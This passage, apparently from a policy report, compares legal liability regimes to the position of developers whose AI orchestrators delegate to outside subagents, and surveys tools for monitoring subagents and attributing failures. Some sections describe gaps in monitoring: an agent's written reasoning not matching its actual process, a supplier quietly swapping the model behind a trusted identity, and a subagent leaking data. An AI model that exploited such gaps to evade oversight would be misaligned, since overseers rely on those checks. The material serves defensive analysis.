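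A test based on ownership has little to do with safety. Spier and Van Loo make the same criticism of rulings that rely on whether the platform physically handled the goods. An Ohio court used that reasoning to reject a father's claim against Amazon over caffeine powder that had killed his son. Amazon could have removed the listing without handling the powder, and customers had already posted reviews on the site that linked to news of another death.

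The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in July 2024 that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods that it stored and shipped for other sellers, and was therefore responsible for recalling them. The case covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm and hair dryers without protection against electrocution. The commission's final order, issued in January 2025, required Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds, but not to pay for injuries. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order.

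Martin predicted that strict liability would make Amazon monitor its sellers more and admit only those that could pay damages and agreed to cover Amazon's losses. Some of what Amazon did after *Bolger* fits the second part. From September 2021 it required sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance that also covered Amazon. It also began paying customers' valid injury and damage claims of up to $1,000 without charging the seller, and said it might pay larger claims if a seller did not respond.

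Insurance makes it more likely that somebody can pay damages, and insurers have a reason to charge dangerous sellers more. But a platform can require insurance without testing any products. Amazon has also tightened its checks on sellers' identities, and it says that its automated system stops bad actors before they can list anything. Liability can't be the only reason for the tighter checks, because a 2023 federal law requires online marketplaces to verify their high-volume sellers. Identity checks make it easier to sue a seller, but they don't show whether the seller's products are safe.

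No published comparison shows that goods sold on Amazon became safer after *Bolger*. Amazon set the same insurance rules for sellers across the country, so comparing California with states that rejected liability would not reveal the rules' effect. The timing suggests that *Bolger* may have prompted these rules, but Amazon was also under pressure from regulators and the press. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 4,000 items on Amazon's site that were deceptively labeled or that federal agencies had banned or declared unsafe.

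### Why a post is easier to remove than a product

Craigslist closed its personal ads section when it faced liability, whereas Amazon kept its marketplace and asked sellers to carry insurance. The most obvious reason is that Craigslist earned nothing from the ads, while outside sellers accounted for nearly 60% of Amazon's sales of physical goods in 2018 and paid it about $80 billion in fees in 2020. Amazon would not have given up that revenue to avoid occasional damages.

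A marketplace like Amazon loses much less by removing one seller than by losing sellers in general. If ten companies offer similar phone chargers, a customer who cannot find one will buy another, and Amazon still collects a fee. A liable marketplace could therefore be careless about wrongly excluding individual sellers while working hard to keep sellers in general. The developer of an orchestrator with ten interchangeable subagents for checking invoices would be in the same position.

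Products are also easier to judge than posts. A laboratory can test whether a battery overheats, but a platform has no such test for a stranger's accusation of fraud. Stratton Oakmont's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so if Prodigy had deleted the messages about his firm to avoid being sued, it would have suppressed a useful warning to investors. An invoice checker is more like a battery than a post, because a developer can test it with forged invoices.

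### Apple, Facebook and other companies' software

Companies that run app stores and social networks are the closest comparison to orchestrator developers, because they have had to supervise software that other companies wrote. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by Bendix and MacKay, traces how Apple and Facebook responded to pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, between 2010 and 2020.

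In 2009 Apple began letting apps charge for extras. Some developers made free games that led children to buy things, such as snacks for a virtual pet, without realizing it. A parent had to enter a password, but neither Apple nor the developer made it clear that this approved a charge and allowed unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. One child spent $2,600 in one game. Apple kept 30% of what developers earned, so it had a financial reason to leave things as they were.

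Parents found the charges on their credit card bills, and many complained, sued or went to the press. The FTC told app stores in 2012 that they should do more, but Apple still denied responsibility. Within ten months, the share of children's games in its store that offered purchases rose from 11% to 30%. Many of these games may have been honest, but the FTC thought the problem had probably grown and announced that it had started investigations.

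Apple settled the parents' lawsuit in February 2013, began explaining in-app purchases two months later, and added a warning about the 15-minute period in early 2014. The FTC made it pay $32.5 million in compensation and imposed a 20-year order. Bendix and MacKay find that Apple complied from then on and later added controls that let parents block in-app purchases altogether.

In December 2009, Facebook changed its settings so that an app could collect information about its users' friends as well as the users themselves, contrary to what Facebook had promised. An FTC order finalized in 2012 required Facebook to describe its data sharing accurately and to check how outside companies protected the data. Within months, Facebook had removed the statement telling users that apps could collect their friends' data, but apps kept collecting it. When Facebook learned that a developer was misusing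 data, a manager would typically phone the developer, ask for assurances and do nothing more.

In 2014 the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica collected data on about 87 million Facebook users through a personality test that only 270,000 people had taken. A newspaper reported on the firm's activities in 2015, but Facebook did not suspend the firm's access to user data until major newspapers published insiders' accounts in March 2018. The next year, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, or 23% of its 2018 profit, and ordered independent audits.

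Facebook reported to the FTC in 2012 that it supervised developers, using questionnaires for outside companies and security audits of some of them (Van Loo, 2020, *The New Gatekeepers*). Facebook also had to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. In its 2018 report, that auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, described Facebook's requirements for app developers by referring to Facebook's own published policies. Facebook chose and paid the auditor, and could have replaced it.

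Bendix and MacKay attribute the difference between the two companies to whether the people harmed could see the harm. Parents saw the charges on their bills and complained, and Apple could expect them to do so again. Facebook's users could not tell that an app had taken their data. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an internal email that he thought "we leak info to developers," but could not recall it causing the company a real problem. The forged invoice is a visible harm, like the charges on the parents' bills, while the leak of the suppliers' bank details is hard for them to see, like Cambridge Analytica's taking of Facebook users' data.

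With only two companies to compare, other explanations are possible. Apple's solution was also cheap, while Facebook's business depended on sharing data. Bendix and MacKay reply that both companies resisted at first, so their business models can't explain the difference. But cost could still be a reason why only one later gave in.

Apple satisfied the FTC mostly by changing its own payment screen. The changes worked whether or not a game developer was honest, so Apple did not need to look inside the games. An orchestrator's developer could similarly require the clerk's approval before any large payment, without learning anything about the invoice checker. Facebook could have given developers less data, but no equivalent screen would have stopped them from misusing the data once they had it.

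Simple controls can miss harm that accumulates. Van Loo describes how Amazon, which faced a similar FTC case over its own app store, began requiring a password only for single purchases over $20. Children could still run up large bills through many smaller purchases. A careless subagent could get around a limit on each payment just as easily, so an orchestrator would need to limit the total as well.

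Monitoring can also fail when the monitored company knows what will be checked. Citibank reviewed recordings of sales calls made by an outside call center, but the call center knew which calls the bank would review and used a misleading script only on the others. Although Citibank had a monitoring program, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made it pay a $35 million penalty and improve its oversight. The bank could have avoided this weakness in its monitoring by choosing calls at random after they took place.

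### The dispute over platform liability

Spier and Van Loo would let courts hold platforms liable in cases like these, where wrongdoers can't pay, victims are bystanders, and the platform could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. They would often extend liability to harm suffered by customers too, because they doubt most users understand the risks. They think a negligence rule would be enough in typical cases, and they reserve strict liability for extreme dangers such as child pornography.

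They would also change the test used in *Stratton Oakmont*, so that courts consider what a platform could have done to prevent the harm rather than whether it had tried to in the past. A platform would then gain nothing by refusing to look. Where a platform would struggle to detect a wrong on its own, they suggest making it liable only after someone has reported the wrong, as in copyright. That would have helped the women who wrote to Pornhub, but it would do little for the furniture maker's suppliers, who can't report a leak they don't know about.

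The main objection to liability is that platforms will remove lawful material. Cox (2022), who helped write Section 230 as a member of Congress, argues in *Section 230 Retrospective* that without its protection, responsible moderation would shrink substantially or might disappear. Some platforms might stop moderating to avoid looking like publishers, while others would delete anything that drew a complaint. The copyright and FOSTA cases support the fear of excessive deletion. Whether platforms would stop moderating depends on what replaced Section 230, since they would have no reason to stop if courts used Spier and Van Loo's test. The First Amendment would still block some claims after repeal, though Brannon and Holmes (2021), in *Section 230*, think it probably protects platforms less than the statute does.

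Spier and Van Loo accept that excessive removal is a danger, but think courts and legislators can limit it. One way is to require platforms to notify users and hear appeals before removal. Another is to reduce damages by the value other people get from the material. Suppose a post harms bystanders by $40, but is worth $15 to its readers and earns the platform $30. The post does slightly more good than harm, but a platform that had to pay the full $40 would delete it. If the court subtracted the readers' $15, leaving damages of $25, the platform would keep it. To do this, a court would have to put a price on the benefit to others, which is hard for a political argument and easier for an invoice check.

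They also dispute the claim that liability stifles innovation. One study they cite found that manufacturers facing low or moderate liability spent more on research as their risk increased, although those facing high liability spent less. Another found fewer new medical device patents where states had capped damages for pain and suffering. Both studies concern physical products, and neither tests how liability affects a young software market. Lawsuits are an expensive way to prevent harm, since victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay.

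Critics also argue that liability favors large firms, because a filter costs about as much to build for a million users as for a billion. Google says it has spent more than $100 million on Content ID. Urban and her colleagues found that smaller platforms, many of which still had people read each complaint, worried that they would have to adopt systems they could not afford. Requiring every orchestrator developer to test thousands of outside subagents could similarly favor large firms, unless developers could share the results.

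In reply, Spier and Van Loo point to research on hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, when US liability was expanding, which found that greater liability risk increased the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20%. This is some evidence that liability does not drive small companies out. But it is not very reassuring about safety, because a company can also limit its liability by putting a dangerous activity in a small corporation with few assets.

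## Did liability for subsidiaries and contractors produce care or avoidance?

Companies that own subsidiaries or hire contractors resemble orchestrator developers more closely than auditors or platforms do, because they decide what work gets done and who does it. That control also lets them move dangerous work to a company that can't pay damages. US law has raised their liability in some industries and lowered it in others.

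### Parent companies and polluted land

A parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. The Superfund law of 1980 created an exception by making the "operators" of a toxic site pay for its cleanup, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. In some regions a parent was liable if it had the power to control its subsidiary, and in others only if it took part in running the subsidiary. Elsewhere it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary for fraud.

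In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court settled the question in parent companies' favor by holding that a parent counts as an operator only if it runs the polluting facility itself. A parent can appoint its subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and monitor its performance without becoming liable.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the earlier disagreement as a natural experiment. They compared plants in regions where the decision reduced parents' liability, about half the total, with plants in regions where parents already had this protection. The data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and the main estimates compare plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemical.

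In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Output and employment did not measurably change, so higher production doesn't explain the increase. The affected plants became 15% to 17% less likely to modify their equipment or production process to reduce waste, but they kept up measures that sound cheaper, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, about as often as before. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit, which fits the theory, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

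Akey and Appel found no increase at plants without a parent company, which should also have been affected if the cause were something else that changed in the affected regions at the same time. They also found no significant change in air or water pollution, which Superfund cleanups mostly don't cover.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. With so many zeros, the average percentage change depends partly on how the researchers treat a plant that goes from nothing to a few pounds. The increase does persist among plants that were already polluting the ground in 1997. The affected plants had also been doing more than the others to reduce waste beforehand, as one would expect if liability had been working, but this makes the two groups harder to compare.

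The study also bears on the worry that companies will avoid supervising if supervision makes them liable. In regions where taking part in a subsidiary's operations had made a parent liable, *Bestfoods* reduced the legal risk of close supervision. If that risk had been the main obstacle to care, pollution there should have fallen. Instead, it rose about as much as in regions where the power to control a subsidiary had been enough to make the parent liable. Removing a penalty for supervision was not enough to produce care here, or among platforms under Section 230.

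### Dangerous work in small companies

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to show up, such as workplace exposures that cause disease. A large company that expects huge claims can hire a small firm to do the dangerous work, and that firm may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Spier and Van Loo defend liability by citing Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate that the number of small corporations rose by roughly 20%, but Ringleb and Wiggins interpreted the increase as a sign that companies were avoiding liability.

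A count of companies can't show why people founded them. Small firms may multiply in a dangerous industry because the work is becoming more specialized, or because large firms are shrinking for unrelated reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared states and years with and without strict liability for polluters. It found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, and that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, although those firms may have specialized in riskier processes. That finding holds only when the analysis allows for the possibility that states adopted strict liability because of their pollution problems.

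This kind of avoidance is attractive because harm takes time to come to light, and that delay is shorter with AI agents. The furniture maker would probably notice a forged invoice within weeks. The suppliers might not learn of the leaked bank details for months, but many occupational diseases take much longer than that to develop. However, a start-up that sells an invoice checker can also close within months.

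### Oil companies that carried more of their own oil

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the minimum federal liability limit for a tanker from $250,000 to $10 million, and let states set higher limits or impose unlimited liability. Twenty of the 23 coastal states chose unlimited liability. Shipping groups warned that responsible carriers would leave US waters to operators with rusty ships and few assets.

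*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) found the opposite. About 20 major oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990, and their share stayed above 60% through 1996.

Brooks explains this with a numerical example. A voyage is worth 100 if the oil arrives safely and nothing if there is an accident, which also causes 1,000 of harm. Careful carriage costs 10 and has a 1% chance of an accident. Careless carriage costs 2 and has a 2% chance. An oil company that carries its own oil does best by being careful, which gives it an expected profit of 79.

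Suppose the oil company instead hires a carrier with assets of only 500. The carrier can pay for only half the harm from an accident, so it will be careless, and the oil company can't see how it behaves. If nobody else has to pay the other half, the two companies together expect to earn 86, so hiring is the better choice. But if the chance that a court makes the oil company pay the remaining 500 exceeds 70%, the oil company is better off carrying the oil itself. If the harm from an accident doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57%. Greater liability can therefore make a judgment-proof contractor less attractive, if courts are likely enough to hold the hirer responsible.

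The oil companies had reason to expect this. Some states had extended liability to cargo owners, and companies also feared for their reputations. Those that still hired independent tankers introduced costly inspection programs. Chevron's shipping arm told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to limit the risk of liability.

Brooks considers other explanations for the shift. Pipelines carried about as much crude as before, so a change in how oil traveled can't explain it. Independent tanker owners had not left the market, and their rates were back to earlier levels by 1992. In the United Kingdom, where liability rules had not changed, the major companies' domestic crude shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and then fell back, while the rise on US tankers was 114% and lasted.

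There are still reasons for doubt. One other country is a weak comparison group. About 65% of the US traffic came from Alaska, so a handful of companies could have produced most of the change. The shift was also oddly fast. The major companies' share of US tanker capacity stayed at about 30% from 1989 to 1991 and only later rose to 42%. To carry the additional oil in 1990, they must have operated other owners' ships or used their own much more intensively, unless the records of who operated each ship changed. The 1990 act also required double hulls, so liability was not the only new pressure on the industry.

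Spills became smaller. By Brooks's figures, tankers and barges spilled an average of 3.3 million gallons a year from 1985 to 1988, before the Alaskan disaster, and 0.8 million a year from 1991 to 1996. The number of spills fell by much less. Better ships, more inspections and the oil companies' greater role could all have contributed, but these totals don't show how much each one mattered.

Oil companies also tried to limit what a spill could cost them. Many moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that didn't reveal the parent. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied changing the name to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. One entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil, bear the risk of a spill during the voyage and return the oil on arrival, for ten cents a barrel. The same law thus led companies both to control shipping more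 directly and to put more legal distance between the ships and the parent company's assets.

Companies elsewhere in the industry were wary of supervising contractors. Brooks describes a case in which a court found enough evidence that Standard Oil controlled a trucking contractor, partly because the company had given the contractor safety manuals. He also cites research by James Rebitzer, which found that petrochemical plants commonly paid outside firms to train and supervise contract workers, although the plants' owners were often better placed to do it.

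### Making Texas drillers buy insurance

Oil and gas wells can pollute groundwater, and a small driller can go bankrupt rather than pay for the damage. Since 2001, Texas has required drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets. Insurers base each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association.

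In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used Texas administrative data to study the effects. Small firms produced less, and their environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

If small drillers had been taking as much care as companies that expected to pay for their damage, the requirement should have changed little. The large response suggests that bankruptcy had been protecting careless firms. But the comparison between small and large drillers is imperfect, because the requirement also affected the large ones when they took over production, and small firms may respond differently to changes in the oil price.

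The requirement applied to the companies doing the drilling and did not make anyone else monitor them. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require the invoice checker's developer to be insured before any orchestrator could use the checker. Such a rule would probably also shift work to larger developers. That shift was good in Texas because the larger drillers had better records, but nobody has shown that large AI developers sell safer subagents than small ones.

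Companies may also look for gaps in such a requirement. The 1990 oil law required stronger proof that tanker operators could pay for spills, but left existing certificates valid until they expired. Shipowners found that by changing a ship's operator, they could apply for another three years under the old terms. Applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994.

### Freight brokers and the truckers they choose

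A freight broker finds a trucking company, known as a carrier, to move a customer's goods. The broker owns no trucks and can choose among thousands of carriers, so its job closely resembles that of an orchestrator picking outside subagents. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of US freight.

A carrier is usually an independent contractor, so someone who is hurt in a crash and sues the broker normally has to claim that the broker was careless in choosing the carrier. This claim, called negligent selection, applies to work that could physically injure people. The injured person has to show that a reasonable broker would not have chosen that carrier and that the choice led to the injury.

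For years brokers argued that a federal law on trucking blocked these claims. That law stops states from regulating brokers' prices, routes and services, but states can still regulate the safety of motor vehicles. The question reached the Supreme Court in a case brought by Shawn Montgomery, who lost a leg when a truck veered off the road and hit his parked vehicle. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest brokers, had hired the carrier, Caribe Transport II. Regulators had given Caribe only a "conditional" safety rating, and Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride* lists documented problems with its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its maintenance and its crash rate.

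On May 14, 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Montgomery's claim against C.H. Robinson go ahead. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026), the Court reasoned that a duty to choose carriers carefully concerns the safety of the trucks they drive. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, where Montgomery still has to prove that C.H. Robinson was negligent.

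The early evidence on how brokers responded is mostly anecdotal. Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026) reports that brokers are using fewer carriers and favoring larger, established ones. Daniel Ilg, who runs a brokerage in Illinois, used to choose from 15,000 to 18,000 carriers and now chooses from just over 8,000. He screens them entirely on government safety data and ignores what his staff have learned from working with them, because he expects the data to be easier to defend in court.

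That looks like a mixture of defensive exclusion and compliance on paper. Some of the carriers Ilg dropped may be dangerous, and official data may reveal risks that a friendly relationship hides. But he has also discarded safety information because he can't easily defend it to a jury. Comparing the later crash rates of the carriers he dropped and kept would show how much of the exclusion was useful.

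Lawyers' advice also points toward paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to document their vetting, set a reasonable policy for choosing carriers and ask hard questions. According to Colodny Fass' *Brokers After Montgomery*, a broker with records of a careful review should be much better able to defend itself. Keeping records doesn't rule out good vetting, and a broker that asks hard questions will learn something from the answers. In Law360's *Key Freight Broker Negligence Win A 'Relief' For Plaintiffs Atty*, one of Montgomery's lawyers predicts that brokers will strengthen their checks and make the roads safer. It is too soon to tell from crash statistics.

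A second case could weaken brokers' incentive to vet carriers. In July 2026 a Texas jury recommended $604 million in damages against C.H. Robinson and two other defendants over a 2021 crash that killed four people. C.H. Robinson's chief financial officer told reporters that the carrier had safely completed almost 270 of its loads and had the highest federal safety rating. If a record like that doesn't protect a broker, brokers may conclude that no amount of checking will. The company is fighting the verdict, and the plaintiffs had also argued that it controlled the shipment closely enough to be responsible for the crash. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty brokers face in overseeing carriers properly without taking too much operational control.

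The developer of an orchestrating agent might face a similar claim if it chose a plainly unfit subagent. But the claim covers work that risks physical harm, so it would fit an agent that orders the wrong medicine better than one that leaks bank details.

### How close the cases are to AI agents

Each case matches some arrangements of subagents better than others, and each comparison breaks down somewhere.

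| Case | Closest arrangement | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and subsidiaries | Copies of the developer's own model | A subsidiary has its own managers and assets, while a copy has neither |
| Hazardous work sold to small firms | Chosen suppliers | Harm from AI agents usually appears sooner than occupational disease |
| Oil companies and hired tankers | Chosen suppliers | Ships are expensive and easy to see, while software can move to another company in a day |
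| Texas drillers | Chosen suppliers or strangers with few assets | A well can't leave Texas |
| Brokers and carriers | Chosen suppliers, or strangers when the carrier is new to the broker | Regulators rate carriers, but subagents have no comparable official ratings |

If the subagents are copies, *Bestfoods* matters mainly when the developer moves them into a separate company. If they are chosen suppliers, the tanker case suggests that heavy liability may lead the developer to bring the work in-house. If they are strangers, Ilg's shorter list is the more likely model. Ilg could use official data, but an orchestrator's developer would have little information about strangers and might refuse nearly all of them.

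### Escape routes for AI companies

The simplest way to avoid liability is to run the business through a subsidiary with few assets. An orchestrator developer could put its agent-selection service in a company with $20,000 in the bank, license the software to it and collect most of the revenue as fees. If the suppliers then won $100,000 over the leak, they would recover at most $20,000 unless they could reach the parent. *Bestfoods* interpreted one environmental law, but it followed the general rule that ordinary oversight doesn't make a parent liable, and courts rarely hold a parent responsible merely because its subsidiary had too little money. An oil company's shipping subsidiary still has valuable ships that creditors can seize, but this subsidiary would own almost nothing. A statute could prevent this by making the whole corporate group liable or by requiring insurance, as Texas did.

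A developer could also put a go-between in the delegation chain. Its orchestrator would hand the invoices to agent B, run by an unrelated company with no assets, and B would delegate to the risky checker. This arrangement resembles that of the man who offered to own other people's oil for ten cents a barrel. Brooks describes a New York court that rejected a similar argument. It held a broker in an oil sale liable for a spill, although the broker said it neither owned nor delivered the oil, partly because the broker was responsible for choosing how the oil would be delivered. A rule for orchestrators would likewise have to apply all the way down the chain, regardless of who is formally the last to delegate.

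A valuable market may keep companies from moving abroad to avoid liability. After the 1990 oil law, several foreign companies said they would stop sending tankers to US ports, but Shell and Elf Aquitaine went on chartering ships there, and most tanker companies stayed because the market was too valuable to leave. An AI developer with many US customers would have the same reason to stay. But a small developer can sell software from anywhere, whereas a tanker has to deliver its oil to a US port, where officials can detain it.

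Liability is harder to apply to open-source orchestrators. Anyone can download the code, change it and run it on their own computers, so the people who wrote it may never know that the furniture maker is using it. They may also be volunteers who can't pay damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Many developers publish code for reasons unrelated to liability, and making volunteers pay for strangers' mistakes would mostly discourage them from publishing. But a company could exploit the exemption by giving away its orchestrator and charging for the model that runs it. Whether the company makes money from the orchestrator's use is therefore a better test than whether it charges for the code.

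Finally, the developer could let users assemble the chain themselves. If the furniture maker researches invoice checkers, signs a contract with one and connects it, it has chosen the checker itself, and a negligent-selection claim against the orchestrator's developer would be weak. The developer could try to get the same protection by showing the clerk a list with one checker already ticked and asking for a click. But a court could look at who compiled the list, who ranked it and who was paid for placement.

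This route makes an orchestrator less attractive to customers, who buy one partly to avoid making such choices. It also works poorly for strangers, because a developer that stops a running task to ask the clerk for approval loses much of the benefit of automation.

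## Can an orchestrator monitor its subagents?

A developer that can't escape liability for its subagents may still be unable to monitor them. Checking a finished piece of work is usually possible and often takes little effort. Following the work step by step is easy when the subagent is a copy of the orchestrator's own model, but often impossible when another company runs it. Even with a complete record, current models often fail to identify the step that caused a failure.

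### What the developer can see

Tomašev and colleagues classify monitoring in five ways, starting with what the developer checks. The developer can check results, for example by comparing an approval with the purchase order, or steps, such as which files the invoice checker opens and where it sends data. Checking results takes less effort but misses the leak of bank details.

The developer can ask the subagent for progress reports or watch a shared system, such as the supplier database, for signs of activity. Watching the database doesn't depend on the subagent's honesty, but it doesn't show what happens on the subagent's own servers.

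A developer monitoring a subagent may see only its inputs and outputs, or its reasoning as well. The reasoning can help explain a strange approval, but it can also mislead the developer because the explanation a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

The last two differences are how much private data the monitoring exposes and whether the developer watches every agent in a delegation chain or relies on each agent to report on the next.

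### Limiting, pausing and revoking

Permissions limit what a subagent can do even when the developer can't see inside it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving each subagent access only to what its task requires, and only until the task ends. If the invoice checker hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on narrower permissions than its own. If the invoice checker starts behaving suspiciously, software should cancel its access and that of every agent below it.

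Someone still has to decide which permissions a task requires, and automated tools are not very good at this. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could spot unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, a language model scored 0.695, while flagging every permission as unnecessary scored 0.601. That small advantage may be partly an artifact of the test data, because one of its six sources always listed the necessary tool first.

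The developer can stop a copy of its own model at any time. It can also cut off an outside checker's access, but it can't switch off software on another company's servers or retrieve bank details that the software has already copied. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter controls, including a person's explicit approval, on actions that nobody can undo.

### Reports from further down the chain

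Suppose the invoice checker sends scanned invoices to a third company's agent, which looks for signs of forgery. The orchestrator's developer has no contract with that company, and the checker's developer may not want to name its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the checker should monitor the third agent and send the orchestrator a cryptographically signed report on its work. The orchestrator would then have to judge only how well the checker monitors others, perhaps with the help of an outside certifier.

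The signature on the report, like the one on a signed agent card, proves who wrote it but not that it is true, and the checker's developer has an obvious reason to describe its own supplier favorably. Even a formal assurance can contain very little. Facebook's auditor, for example, described the company's controls by referring to the company's own policies.

### What each arrangement allows

The table shows what a developer can normally do in each of the three arrangements.

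| | Copies of its own model | Chosen suppliers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See each step | Yes | If the contract provides for it | Rarely |
| See the model's internal state | Only if the developer runs the model itself | Almost never | No |
| Limit access | Yes | For data and accounts on the orchestrator's side | For data and accounts on the orchestrator's side |
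| Pause or revoke | Stops the subagent | Cuts off its access | Cuts off its access |
| Rerun a job from the middle | Yes | With the supplier's help | No |
| Get signed reports on further agents | Rarely needs them | If the contract provides for it | If the stranger offers them |

When the subagents are copies, the developer can see more of their work than the orchestrator does. In Claude Code, only a subagent's final message reaches the orchestrating model, but the software that runs both can record everything in between. Tomašev and colleagues describe subagents that publish events such as the start of a task, a checkpoint or a shortage of resources. They want a standard format for these records, and cite work on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing ordinary software. A common format makes records easier to combine, but an outside company could still decline to share them.

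The protocols that connect agents to each other and to data make some of a subagent's activity visible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for models to reach databases and other tools. If the outside checker reaches the furniture maker's database through an MCP server, that server can log every request the checker makes. The log would show that the checker had read 3,000 suppliers' bank details to approve 12 invoices, but not what it did with them afterward.

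Tomašev and colleagues found several gaps in the main protocols as they stood in early 2026. MCP had no built-in way to limit a tool to certain actions, such as reading particular records. A2A let a subagent send live status updates, but an orchestrator would accept a task as complete once the subagent marked it complete. A2A also had no standard place to attach a proof of the work or a chain of signatures. AP2, Google's payment protocol, could cap what a subagent spent but could not check what the money had bought. Developers can fill these gaps with their own software and contracts when they have chosen the supplier, but doing so is much less practical with a stranger.

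Identity standards have a similar weakness. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. A decentralized identifier lets an agent prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the agent, such as that it has passed a test. SPIFFE, which companies use for cloud software, identifies the running machine or software container. None of these proves which model is producing the answers. A supplier could earn a good reputation with one model, then quietly replace it with a cheaper one under the same valid identity.

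Ramil and colleagues have so far only proposed tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and comparing the agent's behavior with its past record.

### Which agent caused the failure?

If the furniture maker pays a forged invoice, the developer needs to know which subagent to fix or drop. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) began studying this problem systematically. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. Three experts labeled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

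The researchers then asked language models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find the same agent and step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer, and for runs of 93 to 130 steps the models almost never found the right step.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of the shorter Who&When runs and 35.7% of the longer ones. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 45% to 50% of the shorter runs.

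Better methods of tracing failures also help. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the handoffs between agents, checking whether each agent correctly used what it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Quincy and Honolulu. A method that only traced where the wrong answer came from could identify the program as the source of the error. BLADE had the highest average accuracy of eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, finding the agent at fault in 66.8% of cases and the step in 57.6%. Analyzing all the runs cost an estimated $1.90, or about 0.15 cents each.

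BLADE also shows that a developer does not need to check every handoff. It examined 13% to 23% as many handoffs as an exhaustive check and was at least as accurate on three of the four sets of runs compared.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, shorter runs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, longer runs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
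| BLADE | Who&When, shorter runs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, longer runs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When Pro, one system with planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because Who&When Pro uses errors that researchers inserted into runs, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds that these can leave cues that give away the answer. Guo and colleagues removed one cue that would have identified the inserted error in 636 of 811 runs, but others may remain. The Who&When results are a better guide to real failures because agents made those errors on their own. Delegation seems to be part of the difficulty. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test because models already find the fault in nearly all of them.

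Complete records make it much easier to trace a failure to its source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, studied 220 failures for which they had saved everything each agent received and produced. With the full record, and knowing the correct answer to the task, an AI investigator identified the responsible agent 66% of the time and the step where the failure occurred 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, those rates fell to 54% and 17%. An orchestrator developer would normally have the full record for copies but little more than the outputs for outside subagents.

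Access to a model's internals may also help. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models while the models read failed runs. With one model, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model itself identified it in at most 14.3%. The classifiers use the internals of the model that reads the logs, so a developer could apply them to another company's logs. But the developer would need labeled failures for training and a model whose internals it can access, which rules out most rented models.

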